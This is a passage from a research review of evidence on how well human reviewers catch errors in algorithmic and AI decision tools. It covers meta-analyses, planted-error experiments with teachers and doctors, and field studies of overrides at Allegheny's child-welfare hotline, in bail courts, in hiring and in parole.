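All of these experiments were published before July 2023, and tools have since become far more capable. The same researchers have therefore built a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new papers appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. People with generative AI, which produces text or images, did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, from −0.52 to −0.18).

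So the pattern has held despite the change in technology. The earlier study suggested that it might not, because the average effect of combining people and algorithms, compared with the better of the two alone, rose from −0.56 in papers published in 2020 to +0.11 in those published in 2023. The new figure doesn't support the idea that synergy has become normal, although the two studies cover different kinds of tool, so their numbers aren't strictly comparable.

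The loss of 0.35 comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experimenters did not test the AI alone. It shrinks to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The result also applies less clearly to courts and welfare offices, because the researchers excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, which include many of the risk scores they use.

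### What happens when people may adjust the answer

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, directly tested the right to override recommendations. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted the percentile ranks of American high-school pupils in a national maths test. For each of 20 pupils, they saw nine facts, such as family background and favourite subject, and a recommended answer. They could choose whether the recommendations came from a statistical model or another person. The researchers chose recommendations from the two sources that differed by at most two percentiles, and told participants that both sources were equally accurate.

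One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could change it by any amount. The first group chose the model 66% of the time and the second about 73%. Being able to adjust the recommendation therefore made the model more attractive relative to advice from another person. Participants did not have the option of working without advice.

Those who could adjust the recommendations also made slightly worse predictions. They were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 in the other group, yet they were more confident in their answers. They changed 63% of the recommendations, but they changed the worst ones less often and by less. They changed 60% of the recommendations that were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the rest. When they did make a change, it was 9.6 percentiles for these bad recommendations and 11.3 for the others.

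Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed as an "emergency brake". They did fail, but it is hard to see how they could have succeeded when they had only the same nine facts as the model. If the model is badly wrong about a pupil, she has usually done much better or worse than others with a similar profile, and nothing in the profile reveals this. Like Glotz's colleague who thinks he looks tired, the participants had no decisive extra fact, such as a broken leg, to justify a correction.

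For the same reason, the experiment is weak evidence of automation bias, although participants seem to have deferred slightly more to the model. When they changed a recommendation, they moved it about 0.9 percentiles less if it came from the model than if it came from the other person. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that experts or people with more information might adjust more accurately, but suspect that experts would also follow the recommendations less closely.

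### Risk scores and race

Some of the earlier doubts about human review came from experiments with risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to predict defendants' risk. Participants who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score itself, and they could not judge how accurate they or the score had been. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, by the same researchers that year, tested several ways of presenting the score, and participants could not judge accuracy under any of them.

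Most worryingly, Green and Chen found that using the risk score led participants to make higher risk predictions about Black defendants and lower ones about white defendants. People can therefore introduce their own systematic error when they respond to a tool, even if its developers have tested its scores for fairness.

Later work suggested that risk scores can also change what people care about. According to the summary of a talk on these experiments, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, participants who saw risk scores became more averse to risk. Government Technology, a trade magazine, reports that Black defendants became more likely than white defendants to count as high risk, and that participants did not seem to realise their thinking had shifted. Green and Chen (2021) warn in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in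 High-Stakes Government Contexts* that if officials reacted in the same way, public policy would change without democratic deliberation.

The experiments show that people can introduce racial bias when they use a fair-looking score to make a decision, but not that trained staff will do so. Call workers in Allegheny, who knew the job and had the families' files, reduced the tool's racial disparities.

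### How far the results apply to real reviewers

Results vary so much between experiments that an individual office could easily be wrong if it expected review to fail based on the average effect of −0.23. When the 2024 meta-analysis compared people using a tool with the better of the person or the tool alone, about 98% of the variation in results reflected real differences between comparisons rather than chance in who took part. People with the tool were more accurate than either alone in 140 (44%) of 315 comparisons on decision tasks.

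Many participants also had little in common with professional reviewers. Crowdworkers, such as those on Mechanical Turk, provided 164 of the 370 comparisons. They did not differ significantly from other participants in that study, but in *AutoAnalysis* crowdworkers gained less from AI than others did. A caseworker has years of experience and is accountable for her decisions, while a participant who makes a mistake may lose a small bonus. But participants know that somebody is checking their answers, and they rarely face a backlog.

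The most important difference is probably in what people know. If an experimenter gives the person and the tool the same photograph or profile, the person can only help by interpreting it better. This repeats Meehl's contest between clinicians and formulas, but excludes "broken leg" cases, in which the person knows a decisive fact that the formula lacks. Such experiments cannot measure the value of private information, so they are better evidence about reviewers who see little more than the tool does.

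Most of the experiments also count every mistake equally. Vaccaro and colleagues consider this poorly suited to radiology or bail decisions, where rare errors can do great harm.

In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and she recommends that they run the three-way comparison themselves. An office can do part of this without handing any decisions over to the tool. If it keeps the tool's original outputs and later learns the right answers, it can compare how accurate the tool would have been alone with how accurate its staff's decisions were.

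## Experiments that plant errors for reviewers to find

Researchers plant errors to measure how many of a tool's mistakes reviewers notice, which a comparison of overall accuracy does not show. Reviewers see outputs that the researchers know are wrong, such as a mark of 5 for work that deserves an 8, and the researchers record whether the reviewers change them. This measures the catch rate directly, which organisations can seldom do from their own records. If the researchers mix in correct outputs, they can also measure the false-override rate. They can change one thing at a time too, for example by telling half the reviewers that a computer produced the mark and the other half that a colleague did.

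Planted errors are usually far more common than real ones. Researchers often make half or all of the outputs wrong, because they would otherwise need a very large number of cases. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with help from an AI model, whose prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or about one in 44. Reviewers may stop looking for errors when they are that rare, but will soon start looking if every second case contains one. Participants may also suspect that they are being tested. For both reasons, experiments probably overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch at work. They could also understate it, since participants have little at stake and usually can't open a file or telephone anyone.

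Even an accurate catch rate would not show that review is worthwhile. Suppose reviewers override 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, and each case has only two possible answers. In an experiment with 1,000 cases, half of them wrong, reviewers would correct 300 mistakes and introduce 50. If the tool were wrong as rarely as the pathology model, they would correct about 14 and introduce about 98.

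### Marks that are too harsh or too lenient

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether 1,339 Greek teachers would correct an obviously wrong mark. Each teacher saw one exercise in her own subject, with five answers, a list stating which were right, and an existing mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly told teachers either that a colleague had given the 5 or that an AI system had. The teachers then gave their own mark.

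The researchers measured how far this mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 alone was three points off.

| | Average distance, colleague's 5 | Average distance, AI's 5 | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up 22% further from the fair mark if they thought an AI had given it. This estimate adjusts for differences between the teachers, such as their subject and county. The unadjusted difference is about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the AI label had no detectable effect, although the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. An analysis that combined both groups did find that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient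 marks.

Teachers also seem to have corrected marks that were too harsh more fully than marks that were too lenient, regardless of the label. On average, they closed about half of the three-point gap when the mark was too harsh and less than 40% of it when it was too lenient, even though the AI label weakened their correction of the harsh marks.

These are poor results for a task that required little more than counting the right answers. Goulas and colleagues made the task easy so that they could study reluctance to override a mark rather than difficulty in finding the right one. Some teachers may have paid little attention. The survey took a median of about seven minutes, and the reward was a 50-cent donation to charity.

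Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The teachers rated the grader's ability, fairness and other qualities after giving their marks, and perceived ability statistically accounted for 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. This is weak evidence, because teachers may have chosen ratings that justified the marks they had just given. They also rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both scenarios, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh, so it is hard to see how they could have deferred to the AI because they thought it more competent.

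The label had its largest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. In each of these groups, it added 0.44 to 0.53 points to the distance from a fair mark of 8. The effect was close to zero for older teachers, science teachers and those less confident with technology. The intervals for some of these groups overlap, so the differences between them are less certain than the overall effect.

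In optional comments at the end of the survey, three in four of the teachers who expressed reservations about AI marking mentioned individual circumstances, such as illness or a learning difficulty. The exercise included no such circumstances, so the experiment shows only how teachers handle an error they can check on the page. They might do better or worse when the AI has missed something they know about the pupil.

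### Flawed diagnoses

A wrong diagnosis is harder to spot than a wrong total, especially when a language model presents it fluently. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual sources. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations into which the researchers had put errors for three of the six patients.

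Three assessors who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the quality of the doctors' reasoning. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered-advice group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group.

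These averages cover all six patients, so they understate the harm on the three with flawed advice. If the second group did as well as the first on the other three, its leading diagnoses for the patients with flawed advice were right about 62% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how often doctors caught the errors, because some never saw them. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

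The researchers conclude that the errors caused automation bias. Some of the doctors probably followed bad advice against their better judgement, but the trial can't show how many. A doctor who spotted an error and ignored it still lacked the good advice that the other group received, so her score might have been lower even if she followed no bad advice. A third group with no access to ChatGPT would have helped to separate the two effects. It would also have shown whether a tool that is wrong half the time leaves doctors worse off than no tool.

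Neither this trial nor the one with teachers varied how plausible the errors were. Comparing the two would not show whether plausible errors are harder to detect, because the trials also differ in profession, task and time allowed. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's Zurich experiment changed the worst recommendations slightly less often than the others, so larger errors aren't necessarily easier to detect.

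### Whether an AI label makes people more trusting

The Greek teachers deferred more to an AI than to a colleague, at least when the AI was harsh, but Danish doctors deferred less to an AI than to a conventional test. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, gave 372 of these doctors descriptions of six invented patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated the chance of infection, saw a test result and then estimated it again. For some of them the result came from a dipstick, a strip that changes colour in urine, and for the rest it came from a hypothetical AI tool. The researchers told both groups that their test would be positive in 80% of patients with an infection and negative in 60% of those without one.

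Doctors who saw the AI result changed their estimates 41% less than those who saw the dipstick result, and about a third of them largely ignored it. The clinics of the doctors who ignored it were similar to the others in prescribing and quality of care, but used less technology.

The doctors also misinterpreted the AI's results. With this accuracy, a negative result is more informative than a positive one. If a doctor starts out thinking that an infection is 50% likely, a positive result should raise her estimate to 67% and a negative one should lower it to 25%. The doctors took this difference into account with the dipstick but not with the AI. They adjusted their estimates by about the right amount after a positive AI result but too little after a negative one, so they were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

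Doctors made another mistake when they saw both results. Some learned that the AI's prediction already used the dipstick result, so seeing the dipstick as well should have made no difference. They still treated it as new evidence and prescribed antibiotics more often when both were positive than when they saw only the positive AI result. In the example above, the right estimate after two positive results would still be 67%, but a doctor who counted them as independent would reach 80%. Reviewers could make the same mistake whenever they check a tool's answer against facts it has already used. A call worker who sees a high score and then reads about an old referral in the file may think the referral confirms the score, although it may be part of why the score is high.

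Huang and colleagues randomly assigned each invented patient a positive or negative result, so there was no true diagnosis to compare it with and no planted error in the usual sense. The experiment therefore measures how much weight doctors give to a tool. Giving it less weight tends to raise both the catch rate and the false-override rate.

The two experiments disagree about the effect of an AI label, but they compared AI with different things. A teacher may find it easy to overrule a fellow teacher, while doctors have used dipsticks for years and had never seen this AI tool. The AI also came with a description of the records it used, so the label was not quite the only difference. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an earlier study that fits neither pattern. It gave clinicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or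 to a human expert, and found no difference in their accuracy. Whether people trust an AI more or less than another source seems to depend on what that source is.

Across the experiments, people who were comfortable with technology relied on AI more. This reliance led the Greek teachers further from the fair mark, because every harsh mark they were shown was wrong, but it brought the Danish doctors closer to giving the result the weight it deserved. An experiment that shows people only wrong outputs can't distinguish blind trust from reasonable trust in a tool that is usually right.

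### Recommendations that discriminate

Discrimination is hard to spot in a single case. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study from the European Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct discrimination if they knew about it.

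The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to do timed sums and to play a game in which they could repay or keep money that somebody had lent them. They trained models on the results to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models used neither. Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people, as if hiring them or lending to them, and earned more if the person they chose had done well. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a generic one. The researchers showed the professionals which characteristics their model favoured, and warned those with a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

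The warning made no difference to how often professionals followed the AI's advice. According to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues, they followed it in 55% of cases whether or not the AI discriminated. They clearly felt free to override it, since choosing at random between the two people would have matched the advice half the time.

Even this slight influence affected who the professionals chose. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With a fair model this preference disappeared, and with a generic model they tended to favour men. Germans had an advantage without AI, and the fair models did not remove it. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much with AI as without it, so their final choices reflected some of the tool's bias and some of their own.

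Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, because most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, even when the model discriminated. The discriminatory models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones (about 91% compared with 85%), though the researchers did not check these figures on separate data. A professional who followed a generic model may therefore have noticed the discrimination and accepted it for the sake of a better prediction. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, which better detection of discrimination would not change.

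In an American experiment, participants agreed much more closely with a biased tool. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that researchers at the University of Washington asked participants to pick three of five candidates for interview, first alone and then with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, so participants could follow the biased advice without choosing weaker candidates, and no individual recommendation was a mistake they could find. This may be why their choices followed the bias so readily.

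### Explanations, warnings and feedback

Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, tested whether people learn to recognise bad advice with experience. Over several rounds, 1,263 participants made estimates online with an algorithm's help, and they could not tell how good the algorithm was. In economics, a credence good is something whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it, such as a car repair that may not have been necessary. According to an article about the experiment in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

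The explanation helped more participants recognise that the algorithm was biased, but Biermann and colleagues report that the participants' estimates got worse. Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, says only that the quality of decisions did not improve, and concludes that identifying a poor recommendation and correcting it are separate skills. The distinction makes sense for estimates, because someone who discovers that an algorithm guesses too high still has to work out how much to subtract, and may subtract too much.

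Medical experiments also offer little evidence that explanations help reviewers catch errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study it cites, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnosis they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors.

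A warning about a particular case may be more useful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six invented patients with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had again made the advice wrong for three of the patients. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, together with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The researchers averaged the judgements of three language models to get the ratings. Some doctors may have examined the doubtful recommendations more closely, while others may have trusted the traffic light over ChatGPT. Doctors who trusted the light would be just as exposed to any errors it missed.

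Biermann and colleagues had more success with feedback. Participants made better estimates when they saw the right answer after every round, and Walter adds that they also became better at identifying bias. This fits the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, in which explanations seemed to help only when participants also received feedback. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment asked for feedback, saying they could not judge their own performance or the AI's without it. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

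Walter thinks feedback is most promising where the algorithm, task, data and decision-maker all stay the same. Where real cases provide no feedback, an office could plant errors in old or invented cases during training and tell the reviewer straight away whether she missed one.

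## Records of overrides in courts, child protection and hiring

Researchers can also study the overrides that reviewers make in their ordinary work, where the tool's errors occur at their natural rate. But nobody labels the wrong outputs in advance, so researchers must identify them afterwards from whatever the organisation recorded. In Allegheny County, a software fault made the wrong outputs easier to identify.

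### A fault in the hotline's scores

Allegheny's call workers can search the county's records on a family, which contain hundreds of items. The tool condenses these records into a score from 1 to 20, each number covering about a twentieth of cases. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the call becomes a "mandatory screen-in", which a worker can close only with a supervisor's approval. A family can score 20 without getting this label, because the displayed number may reflect the chance of another call rather than the chance of removal.

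The faulty database queries could omit a family's earlier contact with child welfare from the calculation. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared workers' decisions with both the displayed and the corrected scores. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate, such as reports of sexual abuse, and calls about families already under investigation, because workers had no choice in those cases. That left 11,802 calls.

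Workers screened in 66% of the calls that the software had labelled mandatory to screen in, but only 57% of those it had labelled that way by mistake. They therefore overrode 34% of all the labels and 43% of the mistaken ones.

Workers did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. When a call should have had the mandatory label but showed a removal score more than 12 points too low, workers screened it in about as often as calls that had the label. They showed much less sign of correcting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

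These results show that workers did not follow the scores blindly, but not that they noticed any errors in them. A worker who ignored the score and relied on the call and the file would also have screened in more of the underestimated families, because those families had more worrying histories. But workers did not ignore the tool altogether. After its launch, they screened in 71% of the calls whose corrected scores warranted the label, up from 58% before, while the share of all calls they screened in stayed at around 45%. Most likely they combined the score with their own reading of the case, which would correct part of an error without anyone detecting it.

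It is also unclear whether overriding the mandatory labels did more good than harm. Workers overrode 43% of the wrong labels and 34% of all labels, so more than half of their overrides were right only if at least 40% of the labels were wrong. That would be a high share, since most displayed scores were right or nearly so. But the county does not expect workers to investigate every high-risk family. A worker may have a good reason to close a correctly labelled call, for example if an investigator has recently visited.

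All these figures depend on the corrected score being right. The county's later decisions about whether to open a case are a partial check on this. Among the screened-in calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated scores and 15% of the others. Workers therefore seem to have been right to investigate many of the families whose scores were too low. But they closed about 40% of the underestimated calls in this range without an investigation, so we cannot tell how many of those children were in danger.

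The corrected scores may also include information recorded after the screening decision, because records change as a case develops, for instance when staff identify a different adult as the perpetrator. If an investigation prompted the change, a family's corrected score might be higher partly because a worker had screened in the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these updates affected the scores less than the faulty queries did.

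De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly credit the workers' access to the original records, which still showed the history that the tool had missed. The workers had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. Staff hired later, who have always had a score in front of them, might be worse at reading the records. The researchers could only analyse what had already happened, so they could not test either explanation.

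### Race and accuracy at the hotline

Workers in Allegheny also made less racially unequal decisions than the tool would have made alone. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated their earlier study of the hotline after the county sent them better data, and reported the results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table gives the share of children workers screened in, and the share the tool alone would have screened in, for calls where workers had discretion.

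| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers, using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, investigating all high scores | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, investigating only mandatory labels | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

Stapleton and colleagues compare the second row with the third and conclude that workers reduced the disparity by 10.8 points. Part of this reduction may reflect fewer investigations overall, since workers screened in about 47% of these Black and white children, while the tool alone would have screened in about 59%. But the relative gap was also smaller. Workers using the tool were 16% more likely to screen in Black children than white children, compared with 36% for the tool alone. The relative gap would have been 56% if the county had investigated only the cases with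 mandatory labels.

The third row describes a policy that Allegheny never adopted. The racial gap in workers' decisions hardly changed after the tool was introduced. The finding is therefore a good argument against automating the hotline, but it does not show that workers with the tool were much fairer than they had been without it. *Better Together?*, by contrast, found less racial disparity in investigations of low-risk children among workers who had access to a similar tool than among workers who did not.

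The new data reversed one of the original results. In the first analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than the workers who used it (51.0% compared with 46.5%). In the second, the workers were slightly more accurate (50.4% compared with 48.4%). The analyses differed only in how the researchers identified individual children and which calls they excluded. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can show which is more accurate. They also object to measuring accuracy by the outcomes the tool predicts, because these are not what the workers say they are trying to predict. The decision to investigate can also affect the outcome used to judge it, because an investigation can lead to a child's removal.

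### Bail decisions and the outcomes nobody sees

A bail judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Suppose she releases 80% of her defendants, and 16% of those miss a court date or are arrested again. To compare her with an algorithm, we would need to know how many would have missed court or been arrested if she had instead released the 80% to whom the algorithm gave the lowest risk scores. But she detained some of those people, and we cannot observe what they would have done if released.

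Angelova and colleagues, whose paper is now in the *Review of Economic Studies*, got around this problem in a study of 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The court divided the cases among 62 judges by a rota of shifts, so among people arrested at similar times, whether a defendant got a strict or a lenient judge was close to random.

The method starts with a group of defendants whose risk scores are at or below some cut-off. Lenient judges release nearly all of them, and stricter judges release fewer. Angelova and colleagues plot each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate among the people she released, where misconduct means a missed court date or a new arrest. They draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. Its height there estimates what the misconduct rate would have been if judges had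 released the whole group, as an algorithm with that cut-off would do.

They repeat this for other cut-offs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's own release rate. Without chance assignment, the researchers could only have assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

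The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. On average, their decisions led to a defendant misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's at the same release rate, or about 15% of the average misconduct rate. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than if they had released defendants at random, although this figure is much less certain, with a 95% interval from roughly 42% to 97%.

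The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. The line for the full set of cases gives an estimate of 14.7% if they had released everyone. Taken at face value, this means the defendants they detained were less risky than those they released. The margin of error is wide enough that the two groups may have been equally risky, but even that would be a poor result, because the judges' task was to distinguish riskier defendants from less risky ones.

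Even when Angelova and colleagues weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, instead of using the average misconduct rate, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The weighting allows for the possibility that judges might have worried more about violent crime than about missed hearings, although the law in this city told them to consider only the risk of misconduct. The judges were not sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness either. Only about a third of them had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm among defendants who posed the same risk, and the more accurate judges tended to be fairer.

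The results depend on extending the line correctly. A more flexible curve puts the misconduct rate for releasing everyone at 13.5% instead of 14.7%, which would make the judges look worse. A more cautious version of the method extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge. Even under the assumption most favourable to the judges, that all the remaining defendants would have committed misconduct, an estimated 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

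### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a better and a worse group. The division is rough because the estimates for individual judges are imprecise, but it seems to reflect more than luck, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

The better judges overrode the algorithm no less often than the others and used the facts behind its score in much the same way. Algorithms trained on those facts to imitate each group performed almost identically. The better judges outperformed the algorithm that imitated them, while the worse judges did worse than theirs, so the difference seems to come from how the judges used private information.

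Judges had a report on each defendant that included some facts the algorithm did not use. The worse judges were less willing than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult and people for whom court staff had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, even though these facts were better predictors of misconduct.

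The worse judges also reacted more to cases in which somebody had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. Over the four shifts after such a case, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer of their other defendants, while the better judges' release rate hardly changed. The extra detentions did not measurably reduce misconduct among those released. Across all judges, the drop in releases was almost entirely among non-white defendants.

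In a survey that 28 judges answered, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and money when setting cash bail, and less on demographic facts such as race. In court, they set cash bail less often and more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, some judges may have had lower misconduct rates because they chose better conditions rather than because they better predicted whom it was safe to release.

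The two groups did not differ significantly in years on the bench, political affiliation or whether they had a law degree. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. This was the only significant difference among several the researchers checked, so it may be a coincidence.

### Hiring managers and parole officers

Bail judges in this city usually decided before the hearing, which rarely lasted as long as five minutes. Recruiters can learn more about the people they judge. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to jobs similar to call centre work or data entry. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers also had CVs and interviews, and could hire whomever they preferred.

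The main measure of a good hire was how long the worker stayed. This mattered to the firms because half of new workers left within about 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. Workers stayed longer when firms hired with the test. Among those who had left by the end of the study, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an "exception" whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant and rejected a higher-rated one. Across 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when they had similar applicants to choose from. The exceptions did not seem to bring in faster workers either, though the researchers could measure output for only about a quarter of hires. If managers had made exceptions only when an interview revealed something important, those who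 made more of them should have hired better workers.

This evidence is weaker than the bail study's because the firms did not assign managers to make more or fewer exceptions. The researchers also could not see job offers. If every green applicant turned a manager down and she then hired a yellow one, the data would wrongly show an exception. A manager might also make exceptions because the green applicants at her site were unusually weak. Hoffman and colleagues tried to limit both problems but could not eliminate them. Even if the result is right, it describes managers' average behavior, and many individual exceptions may have been justified.

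The design of *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) is too weak to support its more favourable conclusion about overrides. The study covers 8,352 people on parole in Georgia whose risk scores were next to a threshold between two levels of supervision. Parole officers could supervise them more or less closely than the score recommended. When officers chose closer supervision, the rearrest rate within three years was 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower than when they followed the score. Choosing looser supervision made no clear difference.

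Assamidanov and Powell say that parolees were assigned to officers at random, which would have allowed a comparison of strict officers with lenient ones. Their estimates instead compare parolees whom officers treated differently, adjusting for recorded facts. Parolees who got closer supervision than recommended had spent longer in prison and had more arrests for violence, but fewer for drugs and property crimes. The researchers argue that officers picked riskier people for closer supervision, so the true benefit must be even larger, but these mixed histories do not establish that.

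Even with a perfect comparison, an override would still be hard to judge, because it also changes how closely the officer supervises the person. If rearrests fall, closer supervision may be the reason, and it might have worked just as well for people the officer did not choose.

### Overrides that leave no record

Records of overrides can also miss changes that people make before the tool produces its answer. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions across the United States, most of them in Virginia, where pretrial officers interview defendants in jail, enter the facts that determine the risk score and pass a recommendation to the judge. Officers can formally override the recommendation if they give written reasons, but under state guidelines they should do so in no more than 15% of cases.

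Some officers avoided a formal override by changing the inputs. One told Riley that when a defendant was close to the threshold, "I will go back and play with it and change it". The officer meant employment and history of drug abuse, which are partly matters of interpretation. In one agency, one officer defined employment as at least 20 hours' work a week, while another required 30 and did not count odd jobs. Other officers left the recommendation alone and wrote comments to steer the judge away from it.

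If an officer changes an answer to produce a recommendation for release, and the judge then releases the defendant, the tool and the judge appear to agree in the records, and an analyst would not see the override. She might also attribute the officer's knowledge or prejudice to the tool. This may matter less in the bail study, because that city's algorithm relied mostly on age, charges and criminal history, which leave less room for interpretation. The reports there also showed when officers formally intervened. Officers recommended departing from the algorithm in about 8% of cases, nearly always towards detention.

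Riley also found that people made some overrides without believing the tool was wrong. One officer recommended detention for people charged with rape so that the judge would take the blame for any release. The officer was not trying to improve the forecast, so it would be a mistake to count this as a failed attempt to do so.

### Why the hotline and the courtroom differ

The hotline workers seem to have corrected many of their tool's errors, while most of the bail judges made their algorithm's decisions worse. One explanation is that the two groups faced different kinds of error. A fault gave the hotline's tool wrong inputs, and a worker could see the missing history by opening the family's file. A bail judge with an accurate list of previous arrests had no similar record to check, so she could improve on the algorithm only by better predicting which defendants would commit misconduct.

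The hiring study supports this explanation. Managers had private information because they could interview applicants, but those who departed from the test most often still made worse hires. The results from Allegheny also fit. When Stapleton and colleagues judged workers against correctly calculated scores and later outcomes, the workers showed no clear advantage over the tool. They may have been better at noticing what the records contained than at predicting what would happen to a child.

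The two main studies also used different tests. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether hotline workers overrode wrong scores more often than right ones, that is, whether *h* was greater than *f*. Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges' departures from the algorithm improved bail decisions overall. The second test is much harder to pass when a tool is usually right, so the same reviewer can easily pass the first test and fail the second.

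The bail judges might well have passed the hotline test. If a fault had lowered some defendants' risk scores but left the list of previous arrests on the judge's report intact, the judges would probably have detained more of the people whose scores were too low, because they already gave weight to a defendant's record as well as the score. They would have seemed good at correcting a faulty tool, although most of them made worse decisions than a working tool would have.

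Selection may also make the hotline look better than it should. Researchers know what investigators found only for the calls that workers screened in, whereas Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes in their own study. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that Allegheny was unusually open about the fault in its tool. Similar faults elsewhere may have gone unreported, and we do not know whether staff there resisted them.

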